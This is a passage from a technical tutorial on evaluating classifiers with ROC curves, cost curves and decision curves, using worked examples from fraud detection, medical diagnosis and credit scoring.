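The main reason for the failure is that a 95% interval allows a miss 5% of the time at each position, and a curve has to stay inside at every position. With 100 independent positions, only 0.6% of curves would do so. Neighbouring points on a curve are far from independent, so the true figure is usually higher, but there is no reason for it to be near 95%. The intervals are fine for a single FPR chosen in advance, but they mislead a reader who looks along the whole curve for a place where two bands separate.

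Macskassy and Provost had better results with the fixed-width band, a method from medical statistics. The band's edges are two copies of the curve, one shifted up and to the left and the other down and to the right by the same distance. The researcher resamples the test cases many times and picks the smallest shift that keeps 95% of the resampled curves entirely inside the band. These bands held 95.8% of the new curves. When the samples shrank to 625 cases, the bands held only 47%, and no method held more than 57%.

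Macskassy, Provost and Rosset, in *ROC Confidence Bands*, then tested the bands on artificial data with a known true curve. They again recommended fixed-width bands, with caution for very small samples. They also found that a band meant to contain the true curve is too narrow for predicting a future one. It has to be wider by a factor of about √2, because the observed and future curves both vary around the true curve. With samples of 1,000 cases, the widened 90% bands contained 91% to 98% of future curves. With 25 cases, the range was 69% to 96%. Fawcett's example has only twenty cases, so a band around his curve would be a rough guess.

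Cross-validation can also mislead a researcher who wants a single AUC, because the result depends on how the folds are combined. The researcher can average the AUCs from each fold, or merge the scores from all folds into one list and draw one curve. Suppose the first fold has positives at 0.9 and 0.8 and negatives at 0.7 and 0.6, while the second has positives at 0.5 and 0.4 and negatives at 0.3 and 0.2. Each fold has an AUC of 1, so the average is 1. In the merged list, the second fold's positives fall below the first fold's negatives, so the AUC is 12/16, or 0.75.

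*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, by Forman and Scholz, found the same thing with a real text classifier. Its scores in two of four folds were shifted well away from those in the others, even though the software had already converted them to probabilities by a standard procedure. The merged AUC was only 0.80. The paper also found that WEKA, a popular machine-learning package, merged the folds in one of its interfaces and averaged them in another. Two papers could therefore report different AUCs for the same classifier on the same data without either mentioning the choice. Averaging is the safer default for anyone interested only in ranking, because merging also requires scores to be comparable across folds.

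### Perfect ranking with the wrong threshold

That demand is close to what statisticians call calibration. A classifier's scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities, so that, for example, about 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are positive. A ROC curve can't show whether scores are calibrated, because it depends only on their order.

Fawcett illustrated the gap with ten cases scored by a naive Bayes classifier. The six positives all score above 0.999. Two of the four negatives score 0.68 and 0.51, and the other two are just below 0.5. Every positive scores higher than every negative, so the curve goes straight up to (0, 1) and then across, and the AUC is 1. But the natural threshold of 0.5 flags two of the negatives, which puts the classifier at (0.5, 1) on the graph, with an accuracy of 80%.

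Both results are correct, because the AUC describes only the ranking, while accuracy depends on both the ranking and the chosen threshold. Fawcett also considered a threshold of 0.6, the share of positives among the ten cases, but this still misclassifies the negative scored 0.68, so accuracy is 90%. Any threshold from 0.7 to 0.99 would classify all ten correctly.

Fawcett's explanation was that the scores are not properly calibrated. The four negative cases have scores averaging slightly over 0.5, so if the scores were true probabilities, about two of those cases should have been positive. But four cases provide limited evidence, since even with perfectly calibrated scores, all four would be negative about 4% of the time. Checking calibration properly requires enough cases to compare scores with outcomes at several score levels.

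One remedy is to recalibrate the scores. The researcher takes a separate set of labelled cases, measures the share of positives at each score level, and replaces the scores with those shares or with values from a smooth curve fitted to them. The ROC curve stays the same as long as the new scores keep the old order and create no ties. The other remedy is to keep the original scores and choose a threshold from the ROC curve. This is enough for someone who only needs yes/no decisions, but a doctor who tells a patient "you have a 30% risk" needs calibrated scores.

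Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. In the bank's first batch, 20% of the accounts were fraudulent. A program that gave every account a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated on that batch, and its AUC would be 0.5.

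## Ten negatives for every positive: choosing a classifier by priors and costs

A ROC curve shows which pairs of true and false positive rates a classifier can reach, but not which pair to choose. Provost and Fawcett showed how to make that choice using a straight line whose slope combines the class prior and the error costs.

### Expected cost

Take a case at random. The chance that it is a positive equals the prior, and if it is, the classifier misses it with probability 1 − TPR. If it is a negative, the classifier raises a false alarm with probability FPR. On average, then,

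cost per case = prior × (1 − TPR) × cost of a false negative + (1 − prior) × FPR × cost of a false positive

In the bank's first batch, a missed fraud costs $500 and a false alarm costs $10, so the detector's expected cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × 500 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = $12.40 per account. Over 50 accounts that comes to $620, the same total as before.

The formula uses the same cost for every missed fraud, although some frauds are much larger than others. Provost and Fawcett suggested weighting each case by its cost. The bank's TPR would then be the share of the money at risk that the detector catches, rather than the share of frauds.

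### The cost slope

Dividing the formula by the prior and by the cost of a false negative doesn't change which classifier is cheapest. It leaves

1 − TPR + m × FPR

where

m = (cost of a false positive × share of negatives) / (cost of a false negative × share of positives)

The cheapest classifier is therefore the one with the highest TPR − m × FPR, where m is the cost slope. If m is 10, flagging an extra 1% of the negatives is worthwhile only if it catches at least an extra 10% of the positives. The bank's m is only 0.08, so low that flagging all 50 accounts, at $400, would be cheaper than using the detector.

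Points with the same value of TPR − m × FPR have the same expected cost and lie on a straight line with slope m, which Provost and Fawcett call an iso-performance line. For a given m, these lines are parallel, and higher lines have lower expected cost. If a line with slope m slides down from above the top left corner, the first available point it touches is the best classifier.

Metz's test B is at (0.04, 0.40) and test A is at (0.10, 0.70), so the line joining them has a slope of 0.30/0.06 = 5. Metz's sample had 1,000 negatives and 200 positives, so m is also 5 if both errors cost the same. The tests are then on the same line of equal cost, which is why their accuracies tied at 0.87. A hospital should prefer A if its m is below 5 and B if its m is above 5.

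Fawcett's 2006 article compares two scenarios on a graph of several ROC curves, whose letter labels are unrelated to Metz's tests. In the first scenario, there are ten negatives for every positive and the two errors cost the same, so m is 10. A line this steep first touches curve A, which does best at low false positive rates. In the second, the classes are balanced but a false negative costs ten times as much as a false positive, so m is 1/10. This almost flat line first touches curve C, which does best at high true positive rates.

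Provost and Fawcett's earlier version kept the class balance at five negatives for every positive. With equal costs, m was 5 and A was best. When a false negative cost 25 times as much as a false positive, m fell to 1/5 and C was best.

The prior and the costs affect the choice of classifier only through m. If false negatives in Fawcett's first scenario instead cost ten times as much as false positives, this would exactly offset the rarity of positives. The slope m would be 1, and TPR − m × FPR would be Youden's index.

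A team that doesn't know its costs exactly can work with a range of slopes. Provost and Fawcett assumed five negatives for every positive, a cost of $10 to $20 for a false alarm, and a cost of $200 to $250 for a missed positive. The slope is then between 0.2 and 0.5. In their example the same classifier was best throughout this range, so better cost estimates would at most have changed its threshold. With a range from 0.5 to 3, any of three classifiers could be best, so it would be worth finding out more about the costs.

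### The convex hull

Some classifiers are never the cheapest, whatever the costs. A screening model for poor wellbeing among adults in Indian informal settlements gives a real example. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* reports its results at several cut-offs, including these three:

| Cut-off | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
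| 0.25 | 192 | 66 |
| 0.15 | 195 | 99 |
| 0.075 | 207 | 150 |

The middle cut-off, 0.15, has a TPR of 0.89 and an FPR of 0.07, but it is never the best of the three. Lowering the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.15 finds three more people and adds 33 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing someone is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it again, to 0.075, finds another 12 people and adds 51 false alarms, which is worthwhile as soon as a miss is 4.25 times as bad. So if misses are bad enough to justify moving from 0.25 to 0.15, they also justify going on to 0.075.

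On the graph, the middle point lies below the straight line joining the other two. The ROC convex hull extends this idea to any number of classifiers. The hull is the path a string would take if it ran from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and were pulled tight over the top of all the points. It gets flatter from left to right, and each corner is the best choice for values of m between the slopes of the two edges that meet there.

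A point below the hull never has the lowest expected cost. The position directly above it on an edge of the hull has the same FPR and a higher TPR, so its expected cost is lower. Expected cost changes at a constant rate along a straight edge, so at least one end of that edge has an expected cost no higher than that position's.

A curve can be far above the diagonal, and even above every other curve for part of its length, but still never be the best choice because it passes below an edge of the hull that joins two of its rivals. This happens to curve B in Provost and Fawcett's example, so the team in the example could discard B without knowing the prior or the costs. They could also discard any new classifier that doesn't extend the hull.

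A hull drawn from test results favours points that did well by chance. Fawcett's curve for twenty cases has 21 points, and only four of them can have the lowest expected cost if both kinds of error cost something: (0, 0.2), (0.1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.9, 1). The point for the obvious threshold of 0.5 is not among them. With only ten cases in each class, a second sample could easily produce a different four. The margin is also narrow in the wellbeing data, where three more true positives at the middle cut-off would have put it on the hull. Provost and Fawcett assumed that the estimates of TPR and FPR were very good, and without that assumption it would be rash to discard a classifier just below the hull.

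The hull also doesn't make it easy to see how much a wrong choice would cost. Cost curves, which Drummond and Holte proposed in 2000, plot the cost itself against the operating conditions. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025), in *Partial VOROS*, scale the cost so that a perfect classifier gets 0 and one that is always wrong gets 1:

scaled cost = t × FPR + (1 − t) × (1 − TPR), where t = m/(1 + m)

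Each ROC point becomes a straight line as t goes from 0 to 1. The line for Metz's test A falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the line for B falls from 0.60 to 0.04. They cross at t = 5/6, or m = 5. B is better to the right of the crossing, but never by more than 0.06, while A's advantage to the left grows to 0.30. A hospital that does not know its m would therefore risk much less by buying A. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that the lowest line at each value of t belongs to a point on the ROC convex hull, so the same classifiers are worth keeping on either graph.

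### How often does one algorithm win everywhere?

The hull would have little practical use if one learning algorithm usually beat the rest under all conditions. Provost and Fawcett looked for such dominant algorithms in two earlier studies. They counted an algorithm as dominant on a data set only if its ROC curve formed the entire hull.

The first study, by Bradley, compared six algorithms on six medical data sets, with tasks such as predicting heart disease, diabetes and bleeding after surgery. No algorithm dominated on any of them. The second, *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, used ten data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data, and excluded those on which decision trees were already at least 95% accurate. It compared decision trees, "bagged" trees (many trees that vote), naive Bayes, and nearest-neighbour methods, which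 label a case from the most similar known cases. Bagged trees dominated on one set, a vehicle-recognition task, and no algorithm dominated on the other nine.

Provost and Fawcett also listed the slopes, m, at which the best algorithm changed. For recognising grass in images of roads, naive Bayes was best when m was below 0.38 and bagged trees were best above that. At equal costs, a slope of 0.38 means 0.38 negatives for every positive, so bagged trees would be the better choice in most applications where positives are rare.

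This is good evidence against assuming that one algorithm will win everywhere, but it probably exaggerates how much the choice matters. A single small crossing anywhere on the graph stops an algorithm from counting as dominant, and small crossings can happen by chance. Four of Bradley's six data sets had fewer than 300 cases. Provost and Fawcett wrote that the contest was very close on some of their sets. On a set of satellite images, the best method alternated between using three neighbours and five as the slope increased, which looks more like noise than a real difference. The count of dominant algorithms also doesn't measure how much money a user would lose by sticking with the second-best one.

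Most researchers still compare classifiers without stating an m. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to help review papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. AUC came second at both and first at CHIL, a conference on health. Reporting accuracy implicitly chooses the m for equal costs and the test set's prior.

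### Why the nearest point to the corner can be the wrong one

Choosing the point nearest to (0, 1) is a popular shortcut that ignores the prior and the costs. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review for medical researchers, lists it among the standard methods.

Take two invented classifiers, P at (0.05, 0.60) and Q at (0.20, 0.85). Q is much nearer to the corner, at a distance of 0.25 against 0.40 for P. Now apply both to 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, with equal costs:

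| | Missed positives | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Q | 15 | 200 | 215 |

Q makes more than twice as many errors as P. It catches 25 more positives but raises 150 more false alarms, because there are ten times as many negatives as positives. The line from P to Q has a slope of 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67, far below the m of 10 here. Q would be the better choice only if a miss were more than six times as costly as a false alarm.

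The shortcut can fail even when m is 1. Suppose one classifier is at (0, 0.60) and another at (0.25, 0.75), and there are 100 cases of each class. The second is nearer to the corner, at a distance of 0.35 against 0.40, but it makes 50 errors and the first makes 40. The distance formula squares the two error rates before adding them, so it penalises one large error rate more than two moderate ones, whereas expected cost is linear in both rates.

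The AUC of a scored classifier is the same whichever cut-off the user picks, so the review's reason for the shortcut, that the AUC should be as large as possible, doesn't support it. If the user keeps only one cut-off and joins its point to the bottom-left and top-right corners, the area under those lines is (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index. The cut-off with the largest area is therefore the one with the largest J, not necessarily the one with the shortest distance.

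Youden's index is correct for one value of m. The wellbeing study used it to set the cut-off of 0.075. There were about 6.3 people without poor wellbeing for every person with it, so using the index means counting a miss as 6.3 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be reasonable for a screening programme with plenty of staff. A cut-off of 0.25 may suit a programme that can follow up only a few people, since it produces 15 fewer true positives and 84 fewer false positives than 0.075.

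The hidden assumption matters more when one kind of error is catastrophic. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) considers an imaginary alliance of four states that vote on whether to retaliate against an attack. A false positive is retaliation against an adversary that has not attacked. Aambø compares voting thresholds using Youden's index and concludes that a majority is usually the best threshold.

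Suppose four states vote independently, each with a 90% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 20% chance when there has been none. Requiring at least three votes gives an FPR of 0.027 and a TPR of 0.948. Requiring all four gives an FPR of 0.002 and a TPR of 0.656. Youden's index is higher for three votes, but unanimity has the lower expected cost once m is above about 11. If occasions without an attack were ten times as common as attacks, and mistaken retaliation were twice as bad as failing to respond, m would be 20.

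This calculation is still incomplete because it treats the prior as fixed. In Aambø's model, the adversary knows the voting rule and attacks if retaliation is unlikely enough. Unanimity makes retaliation less likely, so it could lead to more attacks and change the m used to justify unanimity. Aambø acknowledges that comparing the two rates does not capture everything at stake for the alliance.

### Mailing 800 letters

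Sometimes the user has a fixed budget instead of a price for each error. Fawcett's example came from the CoIL Challenge 2000, a contest to predict which customers of an insurance company would have a policy for a caravan. Elkan, in *CoIL Challenge 2000 Entry*, found that the best single clue was having car insurance with a high contribution. In Fawcett's version, the company has 4,000 clients, expects 6% of them (240) to buy, and can afford to write to 800. It needs a classifier for which

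240 × TPR + 3,760 × FPR = 800

The company has two classifiers. The stricter one, at (0.1, 0.2), would select 48 buyers and 376 other clients, or 424 in all, which would leave almost half of the budget unspent. The looser one, at (0.25, 0.6), would select 144 buyers and 940 others, or 1,084 in all, which is more letters than the budget covers.

Fawcett's solution was to choose between the two classifiers at random for each client, using the looser one with probability k and the stricter one otherwise. The expected rates then lie on the straight line between the two points, a fraction k of the way from the stricter classifier to the looser one. The expected number of letters is 424 + 660k, which equals 800 when k is 376/660, or about 0.57. The resulting point is about (0.185, 0.428), and the company reaches about 103 buyers. Fawcett got 0.53 for k because he rounded the target FPR to 0.18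 before dividing. With that value, the company would send only about 774 letters and reach about 99 buyers.

The company can do slightly better without the stricter classifier. If it writes to 800 clients chosen at random from the looser classifier's list of 1,084, it should reach about 106 buyers. Buyers make up 13.3% of the looser list, compared with 11.3% of the stricter one. On the graph, a straight line from (0, 0) to the looser classifier has a height of 0.24 at an FPR of 0.1. The stricter classifier is only 0.2 high there, which puts it below the hull. Fawcett's example shows correctly how to mix two classifiers, but the best rule to mix with the looser one is to mail nobody.

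Provost and Fawcett proved that mixing can reach every point on the hull, and that the hull contains the best available choice for any number of letters. Mixing is useful only because the number of letters has a fixed limit. Somebody who just wants the lowest expected cost never needs it, because one end of the edge always has an expected cost at least as low as any mixture. Mixing also leaves chance to decide between clients whom neither classifier distinguishes. That hardly matters for advertising, but patients might object to it. If the looser classifier gives scores, the company can write to the 800 clients with the highest scores, leaving chance to decide only ties at the cut-off.

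Hospitals have a similar problem with alarms that warn of a patient getting worse. Ratigan and colleagues point out that intensive care units in the United States average 11.8 patients per doctor, so the staff can't respond to every patient at once. They draw this limit on the ROC graph as a line like the one for the letters, and allow only classifiers below it.

They add a second limit because staff who get too many false alarms may start to ignore all of them. In a survey of critical care doctors in South Korea, the median answer was that at least 28.5% of alarms should be genuine. If 10% of patients are positives, a classifier meets this standard only if its TPR is at least 3.6 times its FPR. The boundary is another straight line from (0, 0), and the allowed points are on or above it. The bank's detector, at (0.3, 0.9), would fail because its TPR is only 3 times its FPR.

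The two limits here can't rule out the whole hull while leaving a point below it acceptable, though Provost and Fawcett warned that two limits together can do this. From any acceptable point below the hull, one can move up and to the left until reaching the hull, keeping the number of alarms the same. This replaces false alarms with true ones, so precision rises.

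## Decision trees that do worse than a constant answer

A classifier above the diagonal does better than random guessing, but someone without a good classifier can instead give the same answer every time, which usually costs less than guessing. The bank's detector is 0.6 above the diagonal, yet on the first batch it costs $220 more than flagging every account.

### Guessing against a constant rule

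On a scale where missing every positive costs 1, a classifier costs 1 − TPR + m × FPR, where m is the cost slope. A guesser who flags a share q of the cases has an expected TPR and FPR of q, so the expected cost is

1 − q + m × q = 1 + (m − 1) × q

This is a straight line in q, running from 1 for "always negative" to m for "always positive". If m is above 1, every extra random flag adds to the average cost, so flagging nobody is best. If m is below 1, flagging everybody is best. If m is exactly 1, all guessing rates cost the same. So no guesser can beat the better of the two constant rules on average. With the bank's m of 0.08, tossing a coin for each of the 50 accounts would cost $2,700 on average, compared with $400 for flagging all of them.

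### The range in which a classifier is useful

A classifier beats "always negative" if 1 − TPR + m × FPR is below 1, which means that m is below TPR/FPR. It beats "always positive" if the same cost is below m, which means that m is above (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). It is therefore worth using only when

(1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR) < m < TPR/FPR

On the ROC graph, the lower limit is the slope of the line from the classifier's point to (1, 1), and the upper limit is the slope of the line from (0, 0) to the point. Doctors call these two slopes the negative and positive likelihood ratios.

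For any point above the diagonal, TPR is larger than FPR, so the upper limit is more than 1 and the lower limit is less than 1. The range therefore always includes m = 1. On the diagonal, both limits equal 1 and the range is empty. A classifier above the diagonal is always useful under some conditions, but these may not be the user's. For example, the range for the bank's detector is 0.14 to 3, and the bank's m of 0.08 is below it.

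Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, use the example of a classifier with an FPR of 0.35 and a TPR of 0.7. It beats both constant answers only when m is between 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46, and 0.70/0.35, or 2. (They label the steeper line with a slope of 2.2, probably because they rounded the coordinates in the text.) With 100 positives, 1,000 negatives and equal costs, m is 10. The classifier then misses 30 positives and raises 350 false alarms, for 380 errors. Tossing a coin would produce about 550 errors, but "always negative" makes only 100. To beat "always negative" here with a TPR of 0.7, the classifier would need an FPR below 0.07.

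The same check applies to the invented classifiers P and Q, which classified the same 1,100 cases. Compared with "always negative", P makes only slightly fewer errors (90) and Q makes more than twice as many (215).

### From ROC points to cost lines

Slopes are hard to judge by eye, so a reader can miss that a classifier is outside its useful range. Drummond and Holte designed cost curves partly to make this visible. The vertical axis is the same scaled cost that Ratigan and colleagues used, but the horizontal axis, x = 1/(1 + m), runs in the opposite direction. It rises as positives become more common or more costly to miss. If both errors cost the same, x is the prior probability of a positive and the scaled cost is the error rate.

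The classifier at (0.35, 0.7) is drawn as a straight line. At the left edge, where x is 0, only errors on negatives count, so the cost equals the FPR, 0.35. At the right edge, only errors on positives count, so the cost is 1 − TPR, or 0.30. The line joining these two heights gives the classifier's cost under every combination of prior and misclassification costs.

The constant rules are also lines, with "always negative" rising from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right and "always positive" falling from 1 to 0. The lower halves of these lines form a tent with its top at (0.5, 0.5). A classifier is useful wherever its line runs below the tent. The example classifier's line does so between x = 0.33 and x = 0.68, which correspond to m = 2 and m = 0.46. With ten negatives per positive and equal costs, x is 0.09. At that point the classifier's cost is 0.35, compared with 0.09 for "always negative".

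The tent also shows why the diagonal is a weak baseline. A guesser's line runs from q at the left edge to 1 − q at the right, so every guesser's line passes through the top of the tent, and the whole ROC diagonal corresponds to that one point. A classifier above the diagonal has a line that passes below the top of the tent, but elsewhere that line may still be far above the sloping sides.

In one example with many thresholds, Drummond and Holte used a ROC graph to estimate the range of x over which the classifier was useful. They took the smallest FPR and the largest TPR on the hull, leaving out the constant rules, and got 0.05 to 0.94. The correct range, read from the cost plot, was 0.14 to 0.85.

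Cost curves also avoid a problem with averaging ROC curves. Suppose two test runs of one method give the ROC points (0.04, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.8). When m is 1.54, both runs have a cost of 0.66, on the scale where missing every positive costs 1. If a researcher joins each point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) and averages the two ROC curves vertically, the best point on the average curve has a cost of 0.78, so the method looks worse than it was in either run. Averaging the cost curves always gives the average cost of the runs, which here is 0.66.

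The vertical axis is only relative, however, so a reader who wants a dollar amount still has to know what each kind of error costs.

### Two credit classifiers that swap places

Drummond and Holte drew cost lines for two classifiers trained on the same Japanese credit applications, where the positives are the applications that lenders approved. One was a rule built by 1R, a program that uses a single test on each application. The other was a decision tree built by C4.5, a standard program that can use many tests in sequence. The tree has the lower cost below x = 0.445, where the lines cross, and the 1R rule has the lower cost above it.

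In this data set 44.5% of the applications are positives, so the two classifiers would tie on accuracy, as Metz's two tests did, if the mix of cases stayed the same and both kinds of error counted equally. The tie depends on that percentage, which is 70% in a similar German data set. Drummond and Holte thought it plausible that neither figure reflects real lending.

Suppose 70% of a lender's actual applicants are good and the two error rates stay the same. With equal costs, x is 0.7 and the single-question rule is better. If approving a bad applicant costs five times as much as refusing a good one, x falls to 0.32 and the tree is better. The crossing point determines which of the two is better, but not whether either is worth using. At x = 0.1, for example, refusing everybody has a cost of 0.1, so the tree is worth using only if its cost is lower.

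### The sonar experiment

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published a comparison of ways to make learning programs take costs into account. The methods included oversampling, which duplicates training examples from one class, and undersampling, which discards some. Both change how much weight the program gives to each class. Domingos tested the resulting classifiers on many data sets with cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1.

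Drummond and Holte approximately repeated the oversampling and undersampling experiments on one of these data sets, a collection of sonar echoes from mines and rocks. They used C4.5 to build decision trees at various sampling ratios and drew a cost line for each tree. The best tree at each x beat both constant rules for x between 0.28 and 0.75 with oversampling, and between 0.25 and 0.82 with undersampling.

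Mines account for 53% of the echoes, so at a cost ratio of 5:1, x is 0.85 if missing a mine is the more serious error and 0.19 if a false alarm is. At 10:1, x is 0.92 or 0.10. All four values are outside both ranges, so at these ratios the user would do better to give the same answer for every echo. At 2:1, x is inside both ranges whichever error is more serious.

If missing a mine is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a tree that correctly identifies 70% of the rocks has to find about 94% of the mines to do as well as calling everything a mine.

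Drummond and Holte wrote that they meant to show how easily researchers can overlook the useful range, not to single out this experiment. They accepted that training with ratios as extreme as 10:1 can make sense, because the resulting tree may be the best one under milder conditions. They objected to testing at those ratios. If two methods both do worse than a constant rule, knowing which is less bad is of little practical use.

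The re-run covers one small data set, and Drummond and Holte gave no margin of error for the ends of the ranges. But they picked the best tree at each x using the same results they plotted, which tends to make the trees look better than they are, so the true ranges are more likely to be narrower than wider.

A poorly chosen threshold can also make a classifier do worse than a constant answer. In Drummond and Holte's *What ROC Curves Can't Do (and Cost Curves Can)*, the curve for naive Bayes on the sonar data is well above the diagonal, but the classifier's error rate with balanced classes and equal costs is about 0.3. In their longer paper, they set the threshold to match the conditions, so that it was 0.2 when x was 0.2. Naive Bayes then did considerably worse than a constant rule when x was below 0.2 or above 0.7. Choosing the threshold by its measured cost gave better results for almost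 all values of x.

### When a ROC graph is the better plot

Drummond and Holte recommended cost curves for most routine comparisons, but they preferred ROC graphs for problems with a fixed workload, such as the insurance company's 800 letters. The workload limit is a downward-sloping line on a ROC graph, but on a cost plot it becomes a point outside the normal range of x. That point would be at x = −0.07 for the letters, and infinitely far away if there were equal numbers of positives and negatives.

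ROC graphs are also easier to read than cost curves when a classifier has many thresholds, because a single point stays visible among many others, whereas a single cost line is hard to pick out unless it is highlighted. ROC graphs work for ranking tasks, which require no yes/no decision, while cost curves apply only to classification. Neither plot has an effective way to show results from several data sets at once.

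### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers have their own method for comparing a model with constant rules, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts from the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would want to intervene. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten prostate biopsies to find one serious cancer. The threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means that the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With w for the odds,

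net benefit = TPR × prior − FPR × (1 − prior) × w

A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, connected the threshold with the ROC graph by showing that the best point is where the curve's slope equals w × (1 − prior)/prior. This is the cost slope m, so

net benefit = prior × (TPR − m × FPR)

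Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and treating everybody has a net benefit of prior × (1 − m). A decision curve plots the model's net benefit against the threshold probability, together with lines for these two rules.

Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One man in ten has a serious cancer. A yes/no test with a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.1 would flag 130 of every 1,000 men, 40 of them with cancer, and miss 60 cancers among the other 870. At a threshold of 10%, the test has a net benefit of 0.03, while biopsying everybody or nobody has a net benefit of 0.

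The useful range of thresholds can be calculated from these counts. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, explains that a model beats treating nobody when the share of positives among flagged patients is above the threshold, and beats treating everybody when the share among unflagged patients is below it. Here the shares are 40/130, or 31%, and 60/870, or 7%, so the test is worth using for thresholds between 7% and 31%. This is the earlier range for m, in units that many doctors will find easier to interpret.

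The invented study also includes a model that estimates each man's risk and has an AUC of 0.79. It does better than the test and both constant rules except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where biopsying everybody is slightly better. Vickers and colleagues consider such a low threshold unreasonable for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy.

### Why the model's probabilities matter

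A cost curve usually shows the cut-off whose errors do the least harm under each set of conditions. A decision curve instead uses the model's probabilities as they are, so a doctor with a threshold of 10% treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. A model that ranks patients well can therefore still do worse than a constant rule. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction by ten. The AUC stays at 0.79, but a man with a 40% risk hears that it is 4% and declines the biopsy.

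Hoessly explains that a model that overestimates risk flags some patients who don't need treatment. This lowers the share of positives among the flagged patients and may make the model worse than the constant rule of treating nobody, especially at high thresholds. A model that underestimates risk fails to flag some high-risk patients, and may do worse than treating everybody at low thresholds.

Fixing one cut-off for every user also narrows the range of thresholds over which a model is useful. Rousson and Zumbrunn modelled 30-year deaths from heart disease among 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it. When the cut-off followed the user's threshold, a model with six predictors beat both constant rules for thresholds between about 0.15 and 0.5. When they fixed the cut-off at 0.306, which maximised Youden's index, the model's net benefit quickly fell below that of a constant rule as the user's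 threshold moved away from it. This cut-off suits a threshold of about 30%, the prior, because m is then 1, as Youden's index assumes.

Researchers disagree about whether decision curves need confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues compare choosing a model to choosing between two bus routes that take an average of 30 and 35 minutes. They argue that a person in a hurry should take the faster route even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, because an observed net benefit varies from sample to sample.

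The bus argument is sound for someone who has to choose today and can use either option without extra effort or expense. A model usually takes time and data to run, so a small, uncertain advantage may not justify adopting it. *Predictors of Salvage After Re‐Exploration of Compromised Free Anterolateral Thigh Flaps*, a surgical study, reported a useful range of 0.23 to 0.80 for a model with an AUC of 0.622. The study had only 58 patients and rightly described its findings as exploratory.

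### What the 2025 guidance recommends

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four essential items to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease.

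Van Calster and colleagues defended the AUC against the charge that it misleads when positives are rare, since its purpose is to measure how well a model separates the two classes. But they wrote that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. To judge usefulness, they compare the model's net benefit with that of treating everybody and that of treating nobody. They also accept expected cost, with a cost curve, as a measure of usefulness.

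ADNEX is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a study of 894 women, 434 had malignant tumours and 460 had benign ones. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with malignant tumours and 164 of those with benign tumours. Its AUC was 0.91, and its net benefit at that threshold was 0.443.

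ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving everybody advanced surgery and 0 for giving it to nobody. Its lead over surgery for everybody is only about 0.014, far smaller than its lead over surgery for nobody. The smaller lead is still worth having, because it is equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women without missing any more malignant tumours.

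ADNEX underestimated risk in this study, which had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. After Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it, the model flagged about 13 more malignant tumours and 105 more benign ones at the same threshold. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and Youden's index fell from 0.60 to 0.40. Net benefit rose slightly, to 0.444, because each extra malignant tumour flagged counts nine times as much as each extra false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using accuracy or Youden's index to assess such models.

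They consider the ROC curve optional because in their experience it adds little beyond the AUC and a good measure of utility. This is reasonable for a model whose users agree on a range of thresholds and treat patients like those in the study. But a standard decision curve uses the share of positives in the study's data, and a hospital with a different share needs the TPR and FPR to redraw it. If 10% of the tumours were malignant and the TPR and FPR stayed the same, giving everybody advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0 at the 10% threshold, and ADNEX's lead would grow from 0.014 to 0.06.

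## Golf days and epidemics: whether the rates hold when the prior changes

ADNEX's larger lead at a hospital with fewer malignant tumours depends on its TPR and FPR staying the same there. Fawcett made the general claim in 2003 that if the proportion of positives in a test set changes, "the ROC curves will not change". In his example, two classifiers had the same ROC graphs on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives as on one with ten times as many negatives. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, still teaches the point this way. Its ROC curves for 50% and 5% positives coincide exactly, both with an AUC of 0.934.

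Both demonstrations, like the bank's second batch, keep the mix of kinds of case within each class the same. In practice, whatever changed the prior may have changed that mix too. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that researchers shouldn't expect the rates to hold when the features a classifier uses are causes of the class, or when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies can change at different rates.

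### Two ways to play more golf

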